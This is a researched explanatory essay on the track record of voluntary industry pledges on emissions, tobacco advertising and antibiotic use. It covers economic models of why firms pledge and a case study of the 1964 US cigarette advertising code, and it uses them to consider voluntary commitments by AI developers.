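# The track record of voluntary industry pledges on climate, tobacco and antibiotic use

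## What a voluntary pledge is and what counts as keeping it

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or an industry to do something that no law requires at the time. Companies have made such pledges for decades about harms their products and operations contribute to. Oil and power companies have made them about greenhouse gases, cigarette makers about advertising, and meat producers and drug companies about antibiotics. Some of these pledges changed what companies did, while others passed their deadlines with hardly anyone outside the company noticing.

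AI developers now make similar promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, which 15 AI companies eventually signed. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The older pledges have had decades to succeed or fail, so they offer evidence on the conditions under which a pledge changed behaviour and on whether those conditions hold for AI developers.

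### Three harms that build up slowly

Warming depends on how much greenhouse gas accumulates in the air. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, gives a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit. Slower emissions therefore only delay warming. Stopping it requires net zero, when removals from the air balance the greenhouse gases still being emitted. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national research agency, projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, the world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more, which is less than four years' worth at that rate. If a company cuts its emissions by a million tonnes a year, each year's cut prevents less than half a millionth of a degree of warming, based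 on the IPCC's estimate. The company pays for the whole cut, but everyone on Earth shares the benefit, including rivals that did nothing.

The harm from smoking can take decades to appear. Among nearly 30,000 smokers with lung cancer in *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea* (Bui, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the average time from starting to smoke to diagnosis was about 43 years for men and 34 for women. Americans' average consumption rose from one cigarette a day in 1910 to ten in 1950 and then levelled off, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, but lung cancer death rates peaked only after 1990 among men and around 2005 among women. Tobacco now kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026).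 The same fact sheet describes advertising as a way of recruiting new users and discouraging existing ones from quitting. So a cigarette company that stops advertising on its own loses customers now, quite possibly to a competitor, while any lives saved are saved decades later, and the benefit goes to those people and their families.

Antibiotics become less effective with use because each dose kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones room to multiply. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 would not have happened if the drugs had still worked on those infections. They forecast 1.91 million such deaths for 2050. Surveillance data from more than 100 countries, summarised by the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP in *WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and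 increasing*, show that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations the WHO monitors. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* compares the drugs' effectiveness to a shared pasture, where each herdsman gains a lot from grazing one more animal and does too little visible damage to have a reason to stop.

Farmers have given antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The pledges that matter most concern medically important antibiotics, which belong to classes doctors also use to treat people. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture, quoted in Beef Magazine, estimated that using antibiotics for growth raises farm productivity by 1% to 3% at most, though they relied on pork and poultry studies because there was little research on beef. A farmer who stops alone loses that gain and still has to sell at the same price as neighbours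 who haven't stopped. If every farmer stops at once, each loses less because prices can rise. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Restrictions on Antibiotic Use for Production Purposes in U.S. Livestock Industries* estimates that a general phase-out would raise prices modestly.

### The forms a pledge takes

The simplest voluntary pledge is a promise by one company. The company picks the target, the deadline and the method of measurement, and it can later change any of them.

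An industry code is a set of rules that competing companies write for themselves and agree to follow. Börkey and Lévêque (1998) reviewed such codes for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*. They found that a typical code stated aims without numbers and did not provide for monitoring, reporting or penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a partial exception, at least in Canada, where it began in 1984 after a run of major accidents at home and abroad and under threat of new legislation. The Canadian industry wrote six codes of practice and, from 1993, sent a team of four, including two people from outside the industry, to assess each plant. These assessments were a step towards verification, which is a check on performance by someone independent of the company making the pledge. But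 the teams looked at whether plants followed the codes and did not measure emissions, and the industry association had never used its power to expel a member that broke them.

A negotiated agreement is a pledge whose terms an industry settles with a government, usually in place of a law. The government typically undertakes not to legislate unless the industry misses its target. A backstop is a law, penalty or credible threat of one that takes effect if companies break their word, and much depends on which firms it affects. Börkey and Lévêque explain that in Germany an industry answered for its target collectively. If it failed, new legislation would apply to every firm, including those that had done their share. That invites free riding, because a firm does best when its competitors cut pollution and it doesn't. The Dutch government avoided this by signing a separate contract with each firm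 and tying the firm's plan to its operating licence. If the licensing authority kept rejecting a firm's plans, that firm would face a stricter licence.

Another type of pledge is a buyer's standard, such as a restaurant chain's promise to buy only chicken raised without certain antibiotics. The chain can drop this promise like any other, but farmers who supply it must meet the standard as a condition of sale and lose the customer if they don't.

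A law differs from all of these because it binds companies that never agreed to it. A court settlement is closer to a pledge because the company agrees to it, but the company does so to end a lawsuit, and the other side can go back to court if the company breaks the terms. Some voluntary agreements become almost as binding as law once a company signs. Dutch firms could choose whether to join an agreement, but a civil court could enforce it once they had signed. Denmark offered energy-intensive companies a reduced carbon tax for promising to make certain energy-saving investments, and a company that broke the promise had to pay back the tax it had avoided.

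### What can happen to a pledge

Suppose a brewery promised in 2015 to halve its greenhouse gas emissions by 2025. The promise could end in six ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised by the deadline | In 2025 an outside auditor confirms that emissions are down 52% |
| Missed | The company fell short and the result is known | The brewery reports a cut of 30% |
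| Diluted | The company weakened the terms before the deadline | In 2022 the brewery changes "halve" to "cut by a quarter" |
| Lapsed | The deadline passed and the company reported no outcome | The 2025 annual report does not mention the target |
| Withdrawn | The company openly gave the pledge up | In 2023 the brewery announces that it has dropped the target |
| Met on paper | The company met the target under its chosen accounting rules, without the real-world change that the pledge implied | The brewery burns as much gas as before and buys carbon offsets, credits that let it count emissions cuts elsewhere as its own |

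Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020, but when that year came, the target was missing from its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The company had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Anyone who read only the latest documents would have thought Finnair was raising its ambitions and missed that its 2020 pledge had lapsed.

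Lapsed pledges are also hard to judge. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang could find no outcome for 31% of the firms whose targets ended in 2020. A few of those firms may have met their targets without reporting it, but success is easy to announce, so more of them probably missed their targets than met them.

A pledge can be weakened before it is signed, and an assessment that looks only at whether industry kept the signed version will miss this. In 1996 German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% by 2005. Critics at DIW, a German economic research institute, pointed out that the federal government had first announced a tougher target, a 25% to 30% cut in total carbon dioxide emissions by the same year.

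The unit in a pledge matters as much as the percentage. Péchiney, the French aluminium company, agreed in 1996 to cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by 19% over the decade to 2000. It also expected to produce 30% more metal, so by Börkey and Lévêque's account it could keep the pledge while its total carbon dioxide emissions rose slightly. Most people would take "a 19% cut" to rule that out. The company hid nothing, and it also promised cuts in CF4, a far more potent greenhouse gas, deep enough to reduce its overall contribution to warming by about a third.

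### What would have happened anyway

A company can keep a pledge without changing anything if it promised only what it would have done anyway. In the German agreement, for example, the target for energy use per unit of output was an average improvement of 1.2% a year between 1987 and 2005, but the improvement between 1970 and 1993 had been 1.8% a year. Over the agreement's 18 years, the target comes to a cut of about 20%, while the old rate would have given about 28%, so German industry could have met the target even if its progress had slowed.

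This is why Börkey and Lévêque treat the ambition of a target and its implementation as separate matters. A record of kept promises shows only implementation. Judging ambition requires an estimate of what companies would have done without the pledge (the counterfactual), which usually comes from the earlier trend or from similar companies that made no pledge. Neither source is fully reliable. The German trend of 1.8% a year includes the oil crises of the 1970s, when companies had unusually strong reasons to save energy, so it may be too demanding a benchmark. Companies that sign also tend to differ from those that don't, since those already planning cuts are the most likely to sign.

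Sometimes there is no comparison group. The government opened England's Public Health Responsibility Deal to organisations across the whole country in 2011, and by March 2015, 781 of them had signed up to pledges on food, alcohol, health at work or physical activity. So Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, judged "additionality", meaning how far the Deal had probably brought an action about. They read the plans that signatories had filed for the physical activity pledges and judged whether each action was new, possibly new or already under way. A cycle-to-work scheme that had been running for years, for example, would count as already under way. They judged only 15% of the listed actions to be a result of the Deal. That figure depends on their reading of short texts, but if anything it is too high, because they took the organisations at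 their word and the organisations had no reason to play down their own efforts.

Signatories also influenced what they would be held to. Major industry representatives filled 16 of the 21 seats in the group that oversaw the Deal. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* found that companies mostly preferred pledges to inform and educate consumers over measures with better evidence, such as restricting their own marketing.

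A pledge can also have a large effect even if the company misses its target. If a company promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40%, but would have cut them by only 5% without the pledge, the pledge accounts for 35 percentage points of the cut. Where a pledge takes the place of a law, it should be compared with that law, because it can improve on business as usual and still leave the public worse off than the law would have. The German agreement covered about 70% of industrial energy use, while the energy tax or waste-heat rules that the government might have imposed would have covered all of it.

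### Which pledges get attention

Researchers choose pledges with a target clear enough to test and data to test it with, so their cases are not a random sample. These requirements rule out most of the vague industry codes that Börkey and Lévêque describe. Researchers also favor pledges that already attract attention. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review, includes four studies of the Responsibility Deal and two of a pledge by large American food manufacturers to cut calories, which the White House had announced. Obscure pledges leave little record; when Lu and colleagues searched news databases for coverage of the emissions targets that had disappeared, they found none.

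It is hard to say whether this makes the record of pledges look better or worse than it is, because companies publicise their successes, while scandals and lawsuits draw attention to the worst failures. Lu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from a list of promises and then looking for the outcomes, which few other studies of pledges do. However, their list includes only firms that had disclosed a target.

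The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* concludes that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary measures is "often questionable". There are clear exceptions, but circumstances usually help explain them. German companies beat their targets for phasing out CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, when substitutes cost no more and consumers were pressing for the change.

A success rate computed from these cases would mean little because of how they come to light. Comparing similar pledges made under different conditions is more useful. French chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1990, when there had been no recent major accident and no law was in prospect. They made the codes of practice optional and relied on self-reporting, and early monitoring data suggested that the programme was having little effect. Börkey and Lévêque attribute the contrast with Canada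 to pressure from the authorities and the public, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

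## Why companies make pledges: the threat of regulation and pressure from rivals

A company that accepts a cost no law requires often expects to avoid a larger one. Canada's chemical companies may have done this when they adopted Responsible Care. Economists have tried to work out how large a cost a company should accept, which depends mainly on how likely a law is and what competitors do.

### The threat of a law

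Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting company a deal and may turn to legislation if the company refuses. In its simplest form, the company's side of the model comes down to one condition:

V ≤ p × R

Here V is what the pledge would cost the company, R is what regulation would cost it, and p is the probability of regulation if the company makes no pledge. The condition assumes that the pledge removes the threat of regulation.

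Suppose regulation would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is 40, so a pledge that costs 30 is worth making. If an election then cuts the chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to 20 and the pledge is no longer worth keeping, even though the pollution is just as harmful and costs just as much to clean up.

This assumes the company can still save the whole 30 by backing out. If it has already spent 25 on equipment, dropping the pledge saves only 5, and a 20% chance of the law is more than enough reason to carry on. So pledges with most of their cost up front should survive a change in politics better than pledges that cost the same amount every year.

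A company facing a possible pollution law would accept a voluntary deal that costs up to as much as it expects the law to cost. The regulator won't accept a deal that does less good than it could expect from trying to pass the law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) sets out both limits, which can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose cutting q tonnes of pollution costs the company q², and each tonne cut is worth 20 to the public. The best law would require a cut of 10 tonnes, which costs 100 and is worth 200, for a net benefit of 100. With a 40% chance of passing that law, the regulator can expect a net benefit of 40, which a voluntary cut of only 2.3 tonnes would achieve. The company would agree to cut up to 6.3 tonnes, at a cost of 40, but it may not have to cut that much.

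Bargaining power determines where the agreed cut falls between 2.3 and 6.3 tonnes. It will be little more than 2.3 if the company can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and close to 6.3 if the regulator can. Either way, pollution falls by less than the 10 tonnes the law would have required, though the deal is better for the public than a 40% chance of that law.

When the chance of a law drops to 20%, the range of cuts that would suit both sides falls to between 1.1 and 4.5 tonnes. The pledge costing 30, a cut of about 5.5 tonnes, is now too large, but a smaller pledge would still work. A weaker threat may therefore lead a company to reduce its pledge rather than withdraw it.

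Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single company, there is always a deal that benefits both sides, and that a more likely law generally leads to deeper cuts. If the law is likely enough, the deal can reach the best possible level of cuts, but this isn't guaranteed. Letting the company choose its own methods can help. If this allowed it to make the full 10-tonne cut at a cost of 60, it would agree to do so once the chance of the law reached 60%.

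Most voluntary agreements have no legal force, so they are easier to sign than to keep. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that unenforceable agreements can do more good than legislation when industry lobbying against the law is very effective and neither side heavily discounts future costs and benefits. A company that cares mostly about this year's profits has little reason to keep paying to avoid a law that may be years away.

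### What rivals do to the calculation

A pledge can also affect sales, goodwill, subsidies and the damages a company expects to pay if something goes wrong. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) includes all four. If G is their combined value to the company, compared with making no pledge, the condition becomes V ≤ p × R + G.

G is negative when a pledge loses the company more business than it brings in. Suppose the company raises its prices to pay for the pledge and loses 25 in sales to rivals that haven't made one. The most it will spend on the pledge falls from 40 to 15, so it will reject a pledge costing 30 even though the chance of a law is still 40%. If every competitor makes the same pledge, nobody loses those sales and the limit returns to 40. A company can therefore sincerely want an industry-wide pledge and still refuse to go first. Going first may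 not remove the threat either, since a government worried about the whole industry has little reason to drop a law because one company has behaved well.

A collective pledge brings a temptation of its own, which is to let the others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and it will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't manage this themselves. Each firm's profit depends on what both of them do:

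| | The other firm takes part | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes part | $96 | $84 |
| This firm stays out | $100 | $64 |

A firm is better off staying out only if the other takes part. Otherwise it is better off taking part, because the alternative is the tax. So one firm makes the whole cut while the other carries on as before. The government still gets its 16 units, but the total cost is $8 higher than if the firms had shared the cut.

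An agreement can therefore survive free riding, but only narrowly. The firm making all the cuts is only $20 better off than it would be under the tax, so it would quit if it lost $25 in sales to the free rider. A tougher target also makes an agreement harder to sustain. If the government wanted emissions down to 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn $36 whether it made the cuts or paid the tax, so both firms might well stay out.

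Free riding also happens in practice. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of it among small and medium-sized firms when trade associations made the agreements. The agency thought this might not harm the environmental results much, but it worried that the agreements could collapse.

### Why poor performers join industry codes

In 1984 a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public outcry reached well beyond the company responsible. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, industry leaders responded by requiring members of their trade association to agree to the Responsible Care codes. Jennifer Nash observes in a volume from the US National Academies that associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently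 unsafe. Other associations have good reason to avoid imposing a code, because it can alienate members, and firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

Firms that share a reputation all have an interest in an industry code, but the worst of them may also join to hide their poor performance. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection, in which the least desirable members are the most eager to join, among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

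Suppose membership is worth 10 to any firm, because regulators and neighbours treat members as responsible. Following the code costs a clean firm 2 and a dirty firm 15. If the association inspects its members and expels violators, only the clean firm joins. If it never expels anyone, the dirty firm also joins, changes nothing and gains 10. The dirty firm may value membership more than the clean firm does, since the clean firm already has a good reputation. Over time, outsiders notice that membership means little, and it loses value. Once it is worth less than 2, the clean firm has no reason to follow the code either.

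Lenox also lists moral hazard, which affects firms that joined in good faith. If nobody checks, a manager who needs to save money can skimp on the code's requirements and still keep the company's membership. The remedy in both cases is to inspect members and punish those that fall short. According to the Tuck School of Business, the American version of Responsible Care had neither effective outside inspection nor a way to punish members. King and Lenox (2000) could therefore use it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study what happens when a code relies on goodwill.

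### Pledges that forestall a law

Companies try to lower the chance of a law, and a pledge is one way to do so. Economists call this pre-emption. Segerson and Miceli's model leaves it out by treating the chance of a law as given. An official of the American appliance makers' association once argued that the industry could avoid regulation only by moving "faster than the government". The Wall Street Journal reported that in 1995 six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms tightened their controls on derivatives trading to try to prevent legal restrictions.

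*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains pre-emption by the time and money that political campaigning takes. Companies move first and choose how much to clean up. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 20. If the industry does nothing, people campaign and end up 30 better off. If the industry voluntarily makes cuts worth 31, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The cuts are weaker than the law, but the public is 1 better off than it would have been with the law and the campaign. The industry avoids both the stricter standard and the cost of lobbying against it.

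If the campaign cost 5, the industry would have to offer cuts worth more than 45 to prevent it, and it might choose to risk the law instead. If the campaign cost more than 50, the industry would face no law even if it did nothing. Pre-emption therefore works best when campaigning is moderately expensive. Companies that can't coordinate do less to pre-empt a law, because each one hopes that the others' efforts will be enough to keep the public from campaigning.

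The public gains in this example because the voluntary cuts don't weaken its ability to get a law later. If they did, Maxwell and colleagues say, people could end up worse off than if they had campaigned from the start. Fleckinger and Glachant describe one way this can happen. Passing a law takes effort, and a regulator puts in less effort when there is less to gain.

The company facing a possible law requiring a 10-tonne cut could cut one tonne before negotiations begin, at a cost of 1. The law would then add a net benefit of 81 instead of 100. If its chance of passing falls in proportion, from 40% to about 32%, the highest cost the company can be pushed to accept falls from 40 to 33. A tough regulator could then secure about 5.8 tonnes instead of 6.3, and the company would save 7. Fleckinger and Glachant found that such early action makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows,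 but better off when legislation is the regulator's only option.

Governments don't always sign voluntary agreements for the public's benefit. Hansen (2005), in *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements*, reviewed case studies and concluded that governments may often use them to shift responsibility to industry bodies, which are less sensitive to criticism from environmental groups. When they do, Hansen's model predicts smaller cuts at a higher cost than under ordinary regulation, though Hansen does not consider the evidence conclusive. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that schemes offering companies publicity and technical help may be weak tools that governments fall back on when a tax is politically impossible. In that case, even a weak agreement may be better than nothing.

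Some evidence suggests that companies cut pollution when they fear regulation. American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which Maxwell and colleagues describe as unregulated at the time, fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more members of conservation groups per head had lower releases per dollar of output, as one would expect if companies feared well-organised opponents. But those states may also have had more demanding customers and employees, whose influence is hard to separate from the fear of a law. The data also begin in 1987, when companies first had to report their releases, so it is unclear whether the decline had already started.

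### Other reasons to pledge

Companies also make pledges to please people they depend on. Fleckinger and Glachant mention customers, workers, managers and investors, some of whom will reward a company for behaving better. These rewards are part of G in the model, and the point at which a company should lose interest depends on which reward it is seeking. The predictions below follow from the model's logic, and companies usually have several motives at once.

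| Motive | When the company is likely to drop the pledge |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a law | When the law becomes unlikely |
| Influencing later rules | When the rules are settled, or clearly not coming |
| Winning or keeping buyers | When buyers stop asking or won't pay the extra cost |
| Reputation with the public | When attention moves elsewhere, probably without an announcement |
| Attracting investors | When investors stop asking or prefer higher returns |
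| Recruiting and keeping staff | When the company can easily replace people who leave |
| Favours from a regulator | When the programme ends |
| Saving money | Rarely, but it would probably have acted anyway |

A company with two reasons to keep a pledge may keep it even if one of them weakens. Suppose the pledge that costs 30 also brings in 15 of extra sales. If the chance of the law falls to 20%, the company will still accept a cost of up to 35, so it keeps the pledge.

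Companies may act early to earn goodwill even when a law is certain. In Segerson's model, a company that moves before the law can choose the cheapest way to meet the standard and get credit for it, whereas it would get little credit for obeying the law later. Such a pledge mostly changes when the improvement happens and how much it costs.

The hope of influencing later rules is harder to observe, because a company can use a pledge to argue against going further. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

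Regulators sometimes offer favours openly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme gave participants more flexible air permits, less frequent reporting and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon) raises the possibility that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so that cleaning up also cuts costs. A company in that position will probably keep its pledge, but the pledge will have done little to cause the clean-up.

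### When competition law gets in the way

If a company would lose sales to its rivals by making a pledge alone, they can all agree to make it together, as American cigarette makers did when they adopted a joint advertising code in 1964. But such agreements may conflict with competition law (antitrust law in the US), which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit competition between them.

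Whether companies can legally coordinate depends largely on what they agree to do. Maxwell and colleagues thought that US law banned agreements to raise prices or restrict sales but, as far as they knew, left companies free to agree on how much pollution to cut. They argued that such coordination could benefit the public and that prosecutors should leave it alone. As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce US competition law, Robert Pitofsky took a similar view in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*. He warned against letting rigid or outdated readings of the law block well-intended self-regulation, but said that courts would not protect schemes designed to shut out innovative rivals or simply to restrict competition.

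An agreement to produce less, or to stop producing for a while, is much riskier. US courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies this rule to a coordinated pause in AI development, since rival companies would be agreeing to hold back new products. The pause would be illegal per se if a judge treated it as a limit on output.

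AI developers face the same difficulty in going first as the company that would lose 25 in sales. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as saying that survival requires coordination to slow down.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The US government published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term, saying they were no longer reliable. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, the two agencies asked for views on possible new guidance in February 2026.

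Uncertainty about the law can be enough to stop a collective pledge. In the worked example, joining one costs the company 30 and saves it an expected 40, so a 10% chance of a competition penalty of 100 would cancel out the gain of 10. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks with shared climate commitments, ran into this problem when Republican politicians in the US raised antitrust objections to it before it closed in 2025.

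## Enforcement by the industry itself: the US cigarette advertising codes

When nine American cigarette makers agreed on common advertising rules in 1964, they were worried about competition law. Accounts differ on how they dealt with this. Time reported that they discreetly obtained antitrust immunity from the Justice Department before discussing a code. In *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on the code, Pontius (1966) writes that an industry lawyer asked the department about the risk and that the companies went ahead without an immediate answer.

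The Cigarette Advertising Code gave an outsider the power to veto advertisements and fine companies. Most of the industry codes that Börkey and Lévêque reviewed had no monitoring or penalties, so this code is a better test than most of whether an industry can police itself.

### A code written to head off a rule

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report linking smoking to cancer, and cigarette sales dropped. But by April manufacturers were shipping almost 5% more cigarettes than a year earlier, according to Time's *Tobacco*. The more lasting threat to the industry came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising and was preparing to require health warnings on every packet and in every advertisement.

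At hearings in March, industry lawyers argued that only Congress could impose such rules. They also told the commission that the companies had been working on an advertising code like the one British manufacturers already had. Senator Maurine Neuberger, who wanted the warnings, called self-regulation "at best fantasy and at worst a dilatory tactic". The companies announced their code within weeks.

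The code's rules on young people were fairly specific. Companies could not advertise in media aimed mainly at people under 21, in college publications or in comics, and they could not hand out samples on campuses. Smokers in advertisements had to be at least 25 and look it. Athletes could not appear as smokers, and celebrities with a special appeal to the young could not give testimonials. Advertisements could not present smoking as "essential to social prominence, distinction, success, or sexual attraction". Because of the word "essential", a company could still show attractive people smoking if it didn't suggest that cigarettes had made them attractive.

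A company could make a health claim if the code's administrator found it medically significant and backed by valid scientific data, or if the advertisement carried a disclaimer he approved. Mentioning a filter did not count as a health claim unless he decided it did.

Companies had to send every advertisement to the code's administrator before using it, and his decision was final. Neither he nor his staff could own shares in a tobacco company. He could fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation and make the violation public. Time put the industry's general advertising at about $200 million a year, or an average of about $22 million a company, so the maximum fine for a violation was less than half a percent of the average company's yearly spending. His veto was probably more powerful than the fine, since it could stop a whole campaign before it started.

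The code had two weaknesses that mattered later. Only the administrator could act on a violation. The fines also applied only to companies subject to the code, which set no penalty for leaving.

### What changed in the advertisements

In June the companies chose Robert Meyner, a lawyer and former governor of New Jersey, as administrator. He first consulted the FTC and the Surgeon General, and for a time he considered limiting advertisements to showing the packet. His eventual guidelines were milder but still went beyond the wording of the code. Companies could no longer put descriptive words in front of "filter", which ruled out brand terms such as "Micronite" and "Deep-Weave". An advertisement that mentioned both filter and flavour had to put flavour first. Meyner also objected to what he called "euphoria", meaning any overall impression that a cigarette contributed to well-being, romance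 or success in business.

The code took effect on 1 January 1965. By then Meyner was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day and said he had required changes to most of the advertisements he saw. To find out what difference the code made, Pontius compared magazine advertisements and recorded commercials from 1964 with those from early 1965 and interviewed people at Chicago advertising agencies.

One Camel commercial had shown men in a weather plane battling through a hurricane and then lighting up. Meyner apparently objected, and the company kept the pictures but replaced the narration with one about a routine day at work. Agency staff estimated that the new recording cost about $400. The approved version of Newport's jingle replaced "smokes fresher" with "tastes fresher". Carlton switched from advertising its tar and nicotine figures to advertising mildness. Pall Mall, Chesterfield and Lucky Strike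 advertisements looked much the same as a few months earlier.

Some changes were more substantial. Sports heroes stopped giving testimonials, models looked older and couples looked more married. Pontius nevertheless judged most brands' advertising "remarkably similar" before and after the code.

That judgement is probably a little harsh, because companies had begun to adapt before the code took effect. Chesterfield advertisements showed rock climbers in January 1964 but a potter and a farmer by October, so a comparison that starts in October misses the change. Pontius also relied on his own judgement of the advertisements and did not measure how the public, especially teenagers, responded. FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon agreed with him, telling the Senate in 1965 that the code had "produced no material improvements in cigarette advertising", but Dixon was not neutral because he was defending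 the commission's own rule.

Meyner was much less strict about where advertisements appeared. He let manufacturers judge whether a television programme appealed to people under 21 and did not check the audiences. A company could therefore obey every rule about the age of its models while millions of teenagers watched its commercials.

### What the code delayed

At first the code failed to prevent FTC regulation. In June 1964 the commission ordered warnings on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July 1965, but it postponed the first deadline after the chairman of the House commerce committee asked it to wait for Congress.

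When Congress debated cigarette warnings in 1965, senators from tobacco states argued that the industry deserved a chance to show what it could do with its code. The law passed that July required a mild warning on the side of each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements for three years. The industry had worried far more about warnings in advertisements than about those on packets. The chairman of R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel and Winston, had said that warning against a product in its own advertising "would subvert the purpose of advertising".

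Pontius thought the code had obviously helped to win this delay, but other factors helped too. Many medical witnesses for the industry disputed that smoking caused disease, broadcasters and advertisers opposed the warnings, and the tobacco-state members were powerful. The code gave opponents of the warnings something to offer in place of a rule, which is roughly how pre-emption is supposed to work, but nobody can say whether the vote would have gone differently without it.

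### How enforcement came apart

A change in FTC policy first weakened the code. In 1960 the FTC had arranged an agreement among companies to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels, and in December 1964 American Tobacco had taken the figures off its Carlton packets to comply with Meyner's rulings. A monograph from the National Cancer Institute explains that the commission reversed itself in March 1966 and allowed factual statements of tar and nicotine content if tests supported them.

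Lorillard, the maker of Kent and Newport, left the code within days. The trade press reported that it was preparing a brand to compete on low tar. Meyner refused to accept the FTC's new position. In May, American Tobacco put the figures back on Carlton's packets and advertised them in newspapers.

Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, explains why agreements of this kind tend to break down. A company that advertises a less dangerous cigarette reminds all smokers that cigarettes are dangerous. The company takes customers from its rivals but bears only part of the industry's lost sales. Suppose such a campaign reduces the industry's sales by $100 million and wins the advertiser $20 million of its rivals' business. A company with a tenth of the market loses $10 million and gains $20 million, so it runs the campaign. A company with 40% of the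 market would lose $40 million to gain $20 million, so it would prefer that no one ran such ads.

Calfee, an economist at the FTC, went further and argued that limits on health claims had hurt smokers. Average tar and nicotine content fell by more than a third between 1957 and 1960, while companies competed openly on the figures, and much more slowly after the 1960 agreement. On this view, the code protected the companies from one another more than it did the public. The argument depends on low-tar cigarettes being safer, which is doubtful. *A descriptive content analysis of greenwashing tactics used in US cigarette advertisements* lists "low-tar" among the terms that companies used to mislead smokers about the harm. Lorillard's departure may therefore not have helped smokers, but the code had no means of preventing it.

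The industry dropped the rest of the enforcement system more quietly. In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996) reviewed the history of cigarette advertising since 1964. They found that the industry dismantled the code's administrative and enforcement provisions soon after adopting it. A revised code in 1990 omitted them entirely, with no administrator, advance screening or fines. They also found that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions in both spirit and letter. A historical review can establish that violations kept happening, but not what share of advertisements broke the rules.

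The companies kept citing the code as proof that they advertised responsibly, and they used it to argue against local, state and federal regulation. The code could serve this purpose even if no one enforced it. In 1991, the year after the revision, they spent $4.6 billion on advertising and promoting cigarettes, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994).

The code did not prevent the next law either. When the three-year bar on advertising warnings was due to expire in 1969, Congress took up the subject again and this time banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. President Nixon signed the ban in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* attributes that date to senators from tobacco states, who wanted the commercials to run during the New Year's Day football games.

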